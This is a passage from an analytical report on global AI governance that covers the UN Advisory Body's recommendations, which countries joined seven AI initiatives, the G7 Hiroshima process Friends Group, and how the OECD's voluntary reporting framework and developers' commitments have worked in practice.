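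The Advisory Body admitted that the UN "holds no panacea" for governing AI, but argued that it could help turn a patchwork of initiatives into a coherent whole. That claim depends partly on the UN's universal membership, which also brings in governments that disagree about surveillance, free speech and state control. The interim report did not yet address the hardest question in the body's mandate, which was what institution should do each job.

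### Nine months of consultation

The Advisory Body received more than 250 written submissions and held 18 discussions on specific topics with over 500 experts. Its last principle, on international law and human rights, had the strongest support. Governments and others wanted more detail on how to carry out the principles, and many respondents thought the plan needed more on data.

The UN technology envoy's office also polled 348 AI experts from 68 countries in May 2024. According to the UN AI Advisory Body's final report, 78 percent were concerned or very concerned about damage to the integrity of information, and 75 percent about states' use of AI in armed conflict. Fewer than half were that concerned about unintended autonomous actions, including loss of human control. The office invited experts from its own contacts and the Advisory Body's, so the poll doesn't represent all AI experts.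 But the results suggest that the people advising the UN saw the dangers differently from the organisers of the Bletchley summit, who had made loss of control one of their two main subjects.

The experts wrote that they did not know whether a utopian or a dystopian future was more likely. They focused on near-term risks and opportunities, which made a large new agency harder to justify.

### Three gaps

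The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024. In it the Advisory Body divided the governance deficit into three gaps.

The first gap was in representation. Of the UN's members, 118 had joined none of seven prominent initiatives outside the UN. The Advisory Body accepted that small groups made sense early on, while governments were experimenting, but thought wider participation would matter more as the rules matured. It also argued that rules work better when more countries take part, because AI products and accidents cross borders.

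Coordination was poor both between the smaller forums and within the UN. The experts counted 27 UN-related instruments, 23 of them binding, that might apply to AI in particular fields such as labour or human rights. Another 29 documents dealt specifically with AI, none of them binding. Each UN agency worked on its own subject with the ministries responsible for it. A ministry of labour might discuss automated hiring at one agency while the telecommunications ministry discussed technical standards at another, with nobody considering the two together.

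The remaining gap was implementation. Governments and companies had made many promises but had no reliable way to follow up on them, and many countries lacked the means to act on theirs. The Advisory Body found that none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. A regulator alone would not solve this lack of computing power, which is a different problem from a company failing to test its model.

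### Seven recommendations

The experts proposed an independent panel of 30 to 50 scientists, serving for an initial three to five years. It would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when a new danger emerged. The panel would build on other work, including the report that Britain had commissioned at Bletchley, and would not necessarily do its own research.

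In a **policy dialogue**, all governments could meet twice a year, alongside existing UN meetings, to compare rules and make them more compatible. One meeting might focus on opportunities and the other on risks. Companies and civil society would take part in some sessions. States could also volunteer information about serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies.

The UN's plan included a **standards exchange**, which would keep a register of AI standards and definitions, debate their quality and identify missing ones. It would not write standards itself. The number of AI standards from four major international bodies had risen from 3 in 2018 to 117 by June 2024, but people still used words such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency" without agreed definitions. A start-up in Nairobi could use the exchange to look up which fairness test a foreign customer meant, though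 the exchange could not make the customer accept a different one.

**A capacity development network** would connect UN-affiliated training centres. The centres would teach public officials about AI governance and give researchers access to computing power, training data and places to test their systems. University students could take online courses, and some promising researchers could spend time at technology companies.

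Governments and companies would contribute money, computing time, models or data to a **global fund** for countries that could not afford them. The Advisory Body estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year. It did not promise every country the most advanced computing, which even rich countries struggled to obtain. A team in Malawi might use the fund to adapt an existing model to Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language, which would cost much less than training a new one.

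A UN body such as the Commission on International Trade Law would start work on a **data framework** of common definitions, principles and standards for AI training data. The framework would cover where data came from and how countries could share it, and might include model contracts and data trusts, in which a trustee manages data for other people. It would not create new legal rights over data.

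A small **AI office** in the Secretariat would support the other six projects, talk to companies and outside organisations, and advise the Secretary-General. The Advisory Body wanted it to be the "glue" between the projects and to help the UN's agencies "speak with one voice". The office would deal with civilian AI and draw some of its staff from those agencies.

The experts called the final report a majority consensus, and no member had to agree with every point. Heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact the same month, and the OECD says they drew inspiration from the report's recommendations. In 2025 the General Assembly created versions of the panel and the dialogue.

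### What happened to the harder jobs

The first job in the interim report led directly to the scientific panel, and the third led directly to the standards exchange. The fifth, on sharing resources, expanded into a network, a fund and a data framework. Less came of the jobs that would have required more authority.

The Advisory Body replaced the proposed UN-endorsed framework with a policy dialogue. It still wanted governments to make their rules compatible, but it now called global governance of every aspect of AI "impossible and undesirable", because states' interests and priorities diverged. The dialogue could "set the framework for international cooperation", a much looser use of "framework" than before. It might eventually lead to new norms or agreements, but the Advisory Body did not propose a text for governments to endorse.

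The seven recommendations also replaced incident monitoring with voluntary reports at the dialogue and warnings from the panel. No one would have to report an accident or coordinate an emergency response. None of the recommendations includes a liability regime or the binding norms that the United Nations' December 2023 press release had listed among the interim report's functions.

The Advisory Body gave two reasons, which it attributed to the feedback. States would have to take on treaty obligations before an institution could monitor or enforce them, and nobody had yet made the case for an institution to do this for AI as a whole.

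The first reason is partly sound, since an inspector needs a rule to inspect against, but an institution can begin with modest duties and acquire more later. States founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, eleven years before they opened the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature, and much of the agency's inspection work now rests on that treaty. The second reason is stronger, because governments in 2024 disagreed about what an AI inspector should look for.

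The Advisory Body was more willing to recommend binding rules for weapons. It urged states to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, as Guterres had asked, and to set clear limits on unlawful uses, including systems that select and attack targets on their own. It thought binding rules were appropriate for a specific use with a long history of negotiation, but premature for AI in general.

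### Why a light office, and perhaps an agency later

The experts were aware of the "practical challenges" of building a large international institution. An office inside the Secretariat could use the UN's existing money, staff and procedures, would not belong to any one agency, and could start work without a treaty. The experts expected AI to affect almost every field in ways they could not predict, so they preferred something easy to adapt.

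The Advisory Body also considered the smaller forums, and said it had assessed where the UN could lead, where it could help with coordination, and "where it should step aside". One diagram places the G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the AI summits alongside the proposed UN bodies, and labels the UN an "enabling connector". This role is more modest than the central one Guterres had claimed for the UN at Bletchley, and the G7 could accept it without giving up control of its own code. If the G7's next revision conflicted with another group's standards, the UN office could bring the two sides together but could not make either change its text.

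The Advisory Body considered an international AI agency but wrote that it was "not recommending this action currently". It expected that judgment to change if the risks became more acute. A stronger institution might then take on monitoring, verification, enforcement and emergency response, and provide remedies for people harmed by AI. If governments agreed on formal safety standards in the meantime, "an eventual agency" could verify compliance with them. The policy dialogue could also discuss stricter measures, such as a ban on developing AI systems that no one could contain or control.

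The Advisory Body chose to wait for acute risks rather than build an agency early, when officials might give it the wrong powers and then find them hard to change. Waiting is also risky, because an agency takes years to build. Governments would have to agree that the danger had arrived, negotiate the agency's powers, ratify an agreement and hire inspectors, while companies went on releasing models.

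### Criticisms and replies

Some commenters on the interim report wanted a new entity with "muscle and teeth", and many international and civil society organisations wanted a system that could respond quickly. The final report did not recommend such an entity. The Advisory Body replied that treaties had to come first. Its summary of the feedback doesn't show how many people held each view.

The later report did more to address the complaint that the first was too vague. It specified the panel's size and term, a timetable for the dialogue and an estimated cost for the fund. But the governments that would have to pay had not agreed to do so, and the experts could not commit them to it.

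Respondents had also asked for action to back up the language about inclusion. The main answer was the fund and the training network, which would help poorer countries more directly than another declaration would. The funding looks doubtful, however. The Advisory Body hoped companies would contribute, but by its own figures the private sector had given the UN's existing Joint SDG Fund only $83,155 since 2017. That fund has a different purpose, and AI companies might find it easier to give free computing time than cash, but the estimate for the AI fund was at least $350 million a year.

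The smaller forums could also admit more countries, which would be simpler than creating a new UN process. The Hiroshima AI process, the OECD's principles and the Council of Europe's treaty are all open in some way to governments that did not write them. The Advisory Body replied that this might not bring in enough countries quickly enough, and that a few governments and companies would still make the decisions. A country that endorses the G7's code after publication can use it, but had no chance to influence what it covers.

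## Which countries were left out of these forums?

To support its case for new UN institutions, the UN Advisory Body checked which of the 193 member states had joined each of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. The seven G7 countries had joined all of them, and 118 countries had joined none.

### The count in full

The UN AI Advisory Body sampled these seven:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019);
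- the G20's AI principles (2019);
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty (2022–2024);
- the Global Partnership's ministerial declaration (2022);
- the G7 ministers' statement on the Hiroshima AI process (2023);
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023);
- the ministerial declaration from the Seoul summit (2024).

| Initiatives joined | Number of countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | The G7 members |
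| 6 | 2 | Australia, Türkiye |
| 5 | 5 | South Korea |
| 4 | 7 | India |
| 3 | 10 | Chile |
| 2 | 23 | China, Kenya |
| 1 | 21 | Russia, South Africa |
| 0 | 118 | Ethiopia, Pakistan |

The Advisory Body named only the countries in the top row. The other examples come from comparing the forums' own membership lists.

The regional split uses the groups in which UN members organise elections. The Western group also includes countries such as Australia, Canada and Israel.

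| UN regional group | Members | Outside all seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| African | 54 | 48 |

The one Eastern European country is almost certainly Belarus, which belongs to neither the Council of Europe nor the G20. The six African countries in at least one initiative were Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa.

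### How far the method fixes the result

No more than seven countries could have a full score, because the Advisory Body's sample included a G7 statement, which only G7 members can issue.

The figure of 118 excluded countries is more robust. Judging by the membership lists, removing any one of the seven initiatives would raise it to at most 134. Removing the Council of Europe group would make the most difference, because about sixteen countries, mostly small European ones such as Andorra and Moldova, are in the sample only through it. The Bletchley and Seoul summits matter surprisingly little, together adding only five countries that had joined none of the other initiatives: Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates.

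The count of 118 missing countries depends mainly on the decision to exclude everything done at the UN. UNESCO's members adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus in 2024. Adding any of these to the sample would have reduced the count to about zero. The Advisory Body wanted to know how much of the world the smaller forums covered, so including UN initiatives would have defeated the purpose, and its report explains the exclusion in a footnote. Its press release, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals for Global* (2024), is less careful. It describes the sample as "seven recent prominent AI governance initiatives" and says that 118 countries "are missing entirely", without mentioning that the sample left out the UN's own initiatives.

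Many of the 118 had been active at the UN. According to the Japanese Foreign Ministry, 123 countries co-sponsored the General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and 145 co-sponsored the July resolution on helping countries build AI skills and infrastructure. Since only 75 countries had joined any of the seven initiatives, at least 48 of the 118 must have co-sponsored the first resolution and at least 70 the second. Co-sponsoring a resolution takes little effort, but it suggests that most of these governments were interested in the subject.

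The Advisory Body also left out regional work, such as that of the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). It did not count a country as taking part merely because the country belonged to the EU or the African Union. Counting EU membership would not change the 118, because every EU country took part in the Council of Europe negotiations itself. But the African Union joined the G20 in September 2023, and counting all its states as G20 members would cut the 118 to 70. The Advisory Body's rule still seems right, because otherwise Malawi would count as a party to principles that the G20 adopted four years before the African Union had a seat.

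A count of countries also leaves out some differences. China and Kenya have the same score, although China has some of the world's leading AI companies. A country that signed a finished declaration counts the same as one that helped write it. The 118 countries that joined none of the initiatives contain well under half of the world's people, since India, China, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil had each joined at least one.

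The Advisory Body thought the gaps in membership had affected what the forums discussed. It listed subjects that mattered to particular regions but seldom appeared on the main agendas: training data, access to computing power, developing skills, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in war. It did not measure this, and the G7 code does cover bias. But access to computing power became a priority of the Global Partnership when India chaired it, which is some evidence that the countries taking part affect which subjects are chosen.

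### The Friends Group

The G7's main response to complaints about its small membership is the Friends Group. Japan's prime minister, Kishida Fumio, launched it with 49 members at an OECD ministerial meeting in May 2024, according to *ICT国際戦略の推進* (2026) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The ministry calls it a voluntary framework of countries that support "the spirit" of the Hiroshima AI process. The Partners' Community, a companion scheme for companies and international organisations, began in February 2025.

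| Date | Friends Group members, including the EU | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49 | None yet |
| February 2025 | 55 | 16 |
| October 2025 | 58 | 26 |
| March 2026 | 66 | 38 |
| August 2026 | 70 | 52 (in October) |

The latest figures come from 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.

The group meets online and, about once a year, in person. Both in-person meetings so far have been in Tokyo. About 40 countries attended the first, in February 2025, and discussed their AI policies, according to December 2025 slides from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The second, in March 2026, drew 34 of the 66 members, with Brazil as an observer. Nine countries, including Cambodia, Laos, Peru and Switzerland, sent ministers, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends* (2026). Attendance fell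 from nearly three-quarters of the membership to about half, while the membership grew.

The second meeting produced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) Action Plan 2026, a list of voluntary projects for the following year. Some concern AI governance and the rest concern putting AI to use. The plan names lead organisations for each, but Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt are the only governments in the group that lead any of the projects. Companies, charities and international bodies lead the rest.

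The most useful project for interoperability is probably Singapore and Japan's planned comparison of the G7 code with ASEAN's guide to AI governance. A developer in Malaysia that already follows the ASEAN guide could then see what else it would need to do to follow the code. Thailand will hold a workshop with the OECD, Britain and Japan to test a set of policy tools on Southeast Asian officials. The World Bank and Japan's communications ministry will run courses for Friends Group members on subjects such as small AI models and applications in local languages.

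Other entries are less substantial. The software company Autodesk mainly lists past work, including publishing more than 40 information cards about AI features in its products. Fayston Preparatory School, in South Korea, will compare the Reporting framework with the way schools govern themselves. The plan has no common budget and no provision for projects that fail to take place.

The partners include most of the large American AI developers and two organisations from the UN system, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the World Bank. UNDP's entry is the most ambitious. UNDP plans to help more than 20 countries prepare AI strategies and to support 14 governments in Africa with computing power and training. It also promises to mobilise $10 billion towards creating 40 million jobs by 2035. The entry doesn't specify how much of this UNDP would have done anyway. Partners take on no financial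 or other obligations, according to the communications ministry. UNDP's participation therefore doesn't mean that the UN's member states have endorsed the G7 code.

### How many of the 118 have joined

In October 2025 the Friends Group had 57 countries and the EU as members, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Comparing the group's member list with the membership of the seven initiatives suggests that six of the 118 had joined: Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Thailand and Viet Nam. Switzerland joined in November, but it was not one of the 118.

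Eleven more countries had joined by August 2026. One was Peru, which was not among the 118 because it had helped to negotiate the Council of Europe treaty. Another was Kazakhstan, which probably was among them. Safin reports in *Japan noted Kazakhstan's strong potential in the field of AI* that the Japanese communications minister welcomed Kazakhstan's participation. Depending on how many of the other nine were among the 118, between seven and sixteen of the 118 had joined after two years, and at least 102 had not.

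Kazakhstan and the six earlier newcomers are all in southeast or central Asia, where Japan has AI partnerships with ASEAN and with the central Asian states. In October 2025 the Friends Group's three African members were Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria, each of which already belonged to at least one of the seven initiatives. The group therefore included none of the 48 African countries that the Advisory Body found were in none of the initiatives, though some may have joined in 2026. The G7's digital ministers seem to have recognised the problem, because in May 2026 they called for more members from developing countries.

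### What membership gives a country

Friends Group members get information about other countries' policies, contact with AI companies and access to training. They can endorse the G7 code, but the ministry's account of the group doesn't mention a vote on its wording. The G7 had finished the code seven months before the group was formed. In December 2024, when the group had about 50 members, the G7 countries settled the questions for the reporting framework among themselves. However, the OECD announced a pilot of the revised questionnaire at the Tokyo meeting in March 2026, which gave members a chance to comment before the G7's ministers commended the final version in May.

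To use the Reporting framework, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership, or that adheres to the OECD's AI principles, according to the communications ministry's slides. A country's membership of the Friends Group does not qualify its companies, so a start-up in Viet Nam, which is a member, would not be eligible on that basis.

The G7 also holds some discussions without other countries. Its digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026 to discuss the security of frontier AI and the protection of young people online. As 春夏冬 reported, Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined only for the item on young people. Four of those five are in the Friends Group. In the security discussion, the G7 ministers considered creating their own high-level group to coordinate on serious developments in frontier AI. There may be good security reasons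 for keeping that discussion small, but countries in the Friends Group cannot expect to be included.

Still, a small country can benefit from joining. Cambodia belonged to none of the seven initiatives. In March 2026 its minister of post and telecommunications, Chea Vandeth, gave one of the two ministerial keynote speeches in Tokyo, on Cambodia's experience with AI (Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications, 2026). The audience included the OECD, the World Bank and several large AI companies. For a government looking for training or investment, those contacts may be worth more than influence over the code.

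### A seat at the UN, and the staff to use it

In the General Assembly, Cambodia has the same vote as the United States. It can propose changes to a draft resolution and break a consensus by asking for a vote. The Friends Group lets countries outside the G7 endorse the G7 code but gives them no such power over its text. Yet the code has more influence on developers than an Assembly resolution does. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had all reported on how they apply the code by November 2025, whereas no AI company has to follow an Assembly resolution.

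Either choice takes staff, and a ministry with two officials working on AI cannot send them to every meeting. The UN alone is hard to follow. When it surveyed 57 of its own entities and related organisations in February 2024, the 44 that replied listed 50 documents on AI governance.

Hosts can make it easier for small ministries to attend by inviting their officials, though this also lets the host decide which small ministries come. Japan's foreign ministry invited AI officials from Brazil and six southeast Asian countries to Japan from 14 to 20 March 2026, a week that included the Friends Group meeting. Four of the seven countries (Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Viet Nam) were among the 118.

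## Have AI developers done what the voluntary codes asked?

Most of the evidence on how developers apply the G7 code comes from the developers themselves, through the Reporting framework. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have each filed two reports, and their first ones describe testing, security and governance of roughly the kind the G7 wanted. But the OECD publishes the reports without verifying them, and several leading developers have never filed one. Researchers outside the G7 have scored companies on similar promises made to the White House in 2023, and found public evidence for only about half of each company's promises on average.

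### How the reporting framework works

In March 2024, under Italy's chairmanship, the G7's digital ministers agreed to monitor the voluntary use of the code, and the G7 asked the OECD for a way to do so. The OECD helped to draft a questionnaire and tried it on 20 organisations from ten countries between July and September, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The volunteers included developers, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI. The final version of the questionnaire opened on 7 February 2025.

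The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions in seven sections and linked each section to particular actions in the code.

| Section | Actions in the code | Example of a question, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 1, 4, 6, 10 | How do you test whether a model is ready to leave development? |
| Managing risks, and security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | Do you have a programme to detect insider threats? |
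| Transparency reports | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Do you give the sources of your training data? |
| Governance and incidents | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Do you report incidents publicly? |
| Content marking | 7, 10 | Do you use labels or watermarks? |
| Safety research | 1, 7, 8 | What research do you fund to reduce environmental risks? |
| Human and global interests | 9 | Do you support training in digital skills? |

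Most of the questions are open-ended. In *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI process), the OECD estimated that the form would take three to four hours. That is very little time for a large developer to account for all its safety work, so the OECD probably expected companies to draw on existing documents.

Whether an organisation may report depends on its country's ties to the OECD or the Global Partnership. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, lists 13 Friends Group countries whose organisations are ineligible, including Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Bogen and colleagues are unsure about three EU members on the list. The rule also appears to exclude companies in China.

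The OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the other conditions for the first version. An organisation had to answer every question, attest that the answers were accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every twelve months. The OECD would publish the answers in full. Its staff would check that the organisation was eligible, had answered every question and had provided working links, but would not assess the substance of the answers. A listing on the OECD's website is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code. The OECD can delist an organisation that acts inconsistently with its report, but it doesn't investigate, so it would have to learn of this from someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee.

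### Who has reported

The OECD has given three totals of organisations reporting in the first round (19, 20 and 25), and each was correct at some point in 2025. Nineteen had reported by 23 April, when the OECD announced the first results in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology company, became the twentieth on 28 May. Five more reported between October and December, including Amazon and the Indian company Infosys, according to the OECD's dated list. The only mistake is on the framework's current home page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, where the OECD writes that its 2025 analysis covered 25 reports. It published that analysis in September, before the last five arrived.

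The OECD launched version 2.0 of its reporting framework on 28 May 2026, mainly to attract smaller organisations. An organisation now says whether it develops models, builds applications or only uses AI, and concentrates on the questions for that role (OECD, 2026). The new version also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Japan's communications ministry says multiple-choice answers have replaced some of the free text. This should make the reports easier to compare, but the OECD still doesn't verify them.

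By 2 October 2026, 31 organisations had reported under version 2.0, and 35 had by 19 November. Sixteen of the 31 had also reported in the first round. Nine of the 15 newcomers were French, including RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport. France chaired the G7 in 2026, so its recruiting probably explains much of the growth. The Canadian company Cohere was the only prominent developer of large language models among the newcomers.

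The other nine first-round organisations, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not reported again by the end of November, although their reports were more than a year old. Amazon was among the more than 50 organisations that pledged in May to use version 2.0. About twenty of them had done so six months later.

Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Apple and the French developer Mistral AI have never reported, although Mistral also made the May pledge, and Meta, xAI and Mistral had supported the testing plan at Bletchley. No Chinese developer has reported either, but this is little evidence of their conduct if they are ineligible. Chinese rules from 2023 do require a provider that finds illegal content or misuse of its generative AI to stop it promptly and inform the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025).

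### What the OECD found in the first reports

In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD. The OECD summarised the results in *G7 AI transparency reporting*.

**Risk assessment and testing.** Organisations assessed risks by combining measurements with expert judgement. Larger technology firms tended to look at risks to society as a whole, and smaller ones at problems in their own sector. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add safeguards. Many organisations used red-teaming, and some used AI tools to test other AI systems. *Shaping trustworthy AI*, the OECD's earlier reading of 19 reports, found that testing in secure environments was standard practice.

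Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI. Few marked AI-generated content with watermarks or cryptographic signatures, and those that did were mostly large firms running pilots. Action 7 of the code asks for such tools only where technically feasible, so a company without them could still say it follows the code.

Organisations had plans for responding to incidents, and several published updates or exchanged warnings with others in the industry. On transparency more generally, firms that sell to other businesses tended to inform their customers privately, through contracts. Organisations had less developed contact with civil society than with governments and universities.

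The OECD describes its results in these summaries with words like "most", "many" and "several", so a reader can't tell whether six or sixteen of the 20 organisations used outside testers. The organisations were also reporting on their own conduct. Bogen and colleagues read 24 of the reports and found most of the answers general and hard to verify. Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. The researchers partly blamed the form, because many questions only asked whether an organisation did something. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are donors to Brookings, and one of the researchers has since joined Amazon's cloud business, but the study is fairly critical of the large developers' reports.

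### Three answers to the same form

OpenAI and Anthropic filed their first reports within ten minutes of each other on 15 April 2025. One question in the reports was how they tested whether a model was fit to move beyond development.

In *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI reported that it gave "more than 100 external red teamers", who between them spoke 45 languages, access to versions of its model GPT-4o for several months before release. OpenAI also named two independent testing organisations, METR and Apollo, and linked to documents with more detail.

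In its report of the same title (2025), Anthropic answered in one sentence, which began "Please see the 'Internal and External Risk Assessments' section of our Transparency Hub". The company also answered most of the other questions by referring to the hub, which is part of its website.

TELUS Digital marked several sections as not applicable, because it does not deploy advanced AI systems, Bogen and colleagues report.

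This doesn't show that OpenAI tested its models more thoroughly than Anthropic, which may have reported just as much on its own site. But anyone comparing the two has to read pages outside the OECD's website that Anthropic can change at any time, so next year's reader may not be able to see what the company was reporting in 2025. OpenAI's answer is much more informative, but it gives the number of testers and not how often they got past the model's safeguards.

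The rest of the first round varied just as widely. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages; the appendix to Bogen and colleagues lists Hitachi's at 18 and Amazon's at 23. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. A customer comparing two suppliers could learn something from each report but would struggle to tell which supplier was safer.

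### How companies scored on their White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 signatories of the American commitments on what they had published up to the end of 2024, rather than on answers to a questionnaire. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside red-teamers or offers rewards for reporting flaws. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on about three-quarters of them. The whole team settled the rest.

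The average score was 53 percent. The table lists eleven of the sixteen companies and whether each has since filed a report with the OECD.

| Company | Score, end of 2024 | First-round OECD report | Version 2.0 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 77% | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 67% | Yes | No |
| Meta | 67% | No | No |
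| IBM | 53% | No | No |
| Nvidia | 50% | No | No |
| Salesforce | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | 43% | No | Yes |
| Apple | 13% | No | No |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average score there as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure. Companies did best on watermarks, averaging 92 percent, but that average is inflated because those that make no audio or image models got full marks automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84 percent.

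The scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. The companies never promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting, and a firm may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Apple also had only five months before the cut-off, because it signed at least ten months after the others. But the researchers were sometimes generous, and gave Meta its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

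The results largely agree with an earlier survey by Heikkilä (2024) for *MIT Technology Review*. Six of the first seven signatories answered her questions. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarks, but less on sharing information and on reporting by outsiders.

### Access for governments before release

At Bletchley, ten companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and governments were to make sure it happened. There is good evidence that two of the companies gave governments access. Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements with the American AI Safety Institute that let the institute examine their models directly. OpenAI said in its OECD report that it signed voluntary agreements with both the American and British institutes in August 2024. It listed its work with them in its answer on whether a model was ready to leave development,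 which suggests that at least some of the testing took place before release.

The other eight companies did not necessarily refuse. The researchers scored promises made to the White House, so they did not count any access a company gave only to Britain, and they looked only at what companies had published. But an agreement to allow testing doesn't show which models a government examined, how long it had, or whether the company changed anything as a result.

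### Did the codes change what companies do?

Even if every report is accurate, it doesn't follow that the G7 code caused the companies' behavior, since there are at least three other explanations.

Companies may be describing what they would have done anyway. Many AI developers were already red-teaming their models when they promised the White House to do so, and the G7 code apparently developed from those promises. Companies will comply immediately with a code that covers what they already do. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they changed because of it. The OECD's first questionnaire had no question about such changes.

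Law is another likely cause. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) notes that companies in the first round often named EU legislation as an influence on their AI governance. Most of them reported while developers were preparing for the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (Inside Global Tech, 2025) points out that the code and the Act also overlap because both draw on the OECD's AI principles. A company that wrote an incident plan to comply with the Act could describe the same plan in its report to the OECD.

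Legal regimes can be much more specific than voluntary codes about incident reporting. Signatories to the EU's code of practice, which helps developers show that they comply with the Act, have between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity. The Future of Life Institute listed these deadlines in the November 2025 edition of its assessment, where it also said it had found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had answered the OECD's questions on incidents by referring to its hub and to an industry agreement on sharing information.

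Companies also choose whether to report. Among the sixteen White House signatories, the seven that later filed an OECD report averaged 68 percent, compared with a little over 40 percent for the nine that never did. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence before the Reporting framework opened, so reporting to the OECD can't have raised those scores. Companies that were already more open were more likely to take part. We can therefore learn little about the rest of the industry from the 2025 reports, and a developer with poor practices can decline to report without consequence.

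Even among the 17 organisations that had helped to develop the framework, fewer than half had reported by late 2025, according to Bogen and colleagues.

### The case for disclosure

Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, argued in a press release (OECD, 2025) that voluntary reporting gives companies "common reference points", spreads good practice and reduces the differences between countries' rules. The OECD doesn't claim that a report proves compliance, but on this view a report is useful even if no official checks it, because a smaller company can read how Microsoft organises its testing and copy what suits it. When version 2.0 of the reporting form came out, the OECD (2026) added that aligning the form with several risk management systems would promote interoperability.

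Researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations to report for *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an article on the OECD's website. Many said that preparing a report had been as valuable as publishing it, because legal, technical and management staff had to agree on who was responsible for what. This is some evidence that the framework changed how companies organise themselves, though the interviewees had all chosen to take part. The OECD says in its summary of the 2025 analysis that transparency is "becoming a norm, not an exception", but 20 volunteers are not enough evidence for that claim.

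Companies can learn from one another's reports only if they are detailed enough, and some participants resist the comparisons that would reward detail. At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several strongly objected when researchers presented a draft scoring system. They feared that rankings would discourage companies from taking part and turn the reports into advertising. The first worry is reasonable while reporting is voluntary, since a company that admits a weakness might rank below one that hides it. But Bogen and colleagues found that some small firms already included promotion in their reports, even without a ranking.

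After the ministers' meeting of 20 October 2026, the French chair's statement listed the framework among existing work that could help members understand and share information about the risks of frontier AI, 春夏冬 reported. The framework is poorly suited to urgent warnings. Organisations update their reports about once a year, the OECD publishes them in full, and the rules forbid organisations to include confidential or sensitive information. A developer that discovered a dangerous capability in an unreleased model would have to tell governments another way.

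## How do the UN and the smaller forums divide the work?

When Guterres appointed his advisers in October 2023, the UN's member states had not voted for any work on AI. The General Assembly backed this work in stages, and in August 2025 it created the UN Scientific Panel and the UN Global Dialogue. By then the G7, the OECD and the AI summits had been working on some of the same subjects for two years. Governments have never agreed which forum should do which job, so we can only judge the division of work from what each forum has produced.

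### How the UN process became formal

In March 2024, the members of the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, led by the United States. They agreed to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and called on states and companies not to use systems that nobody can operate in line with human rights law. China led another resolution in July, on helping developing countries acquire AI skills and infrastructure. Each country supported the other's resolution. The Chinese resolution also included a call for open and non-discriminatory conditions for business, which suited China because it faced American limits on chip sales.

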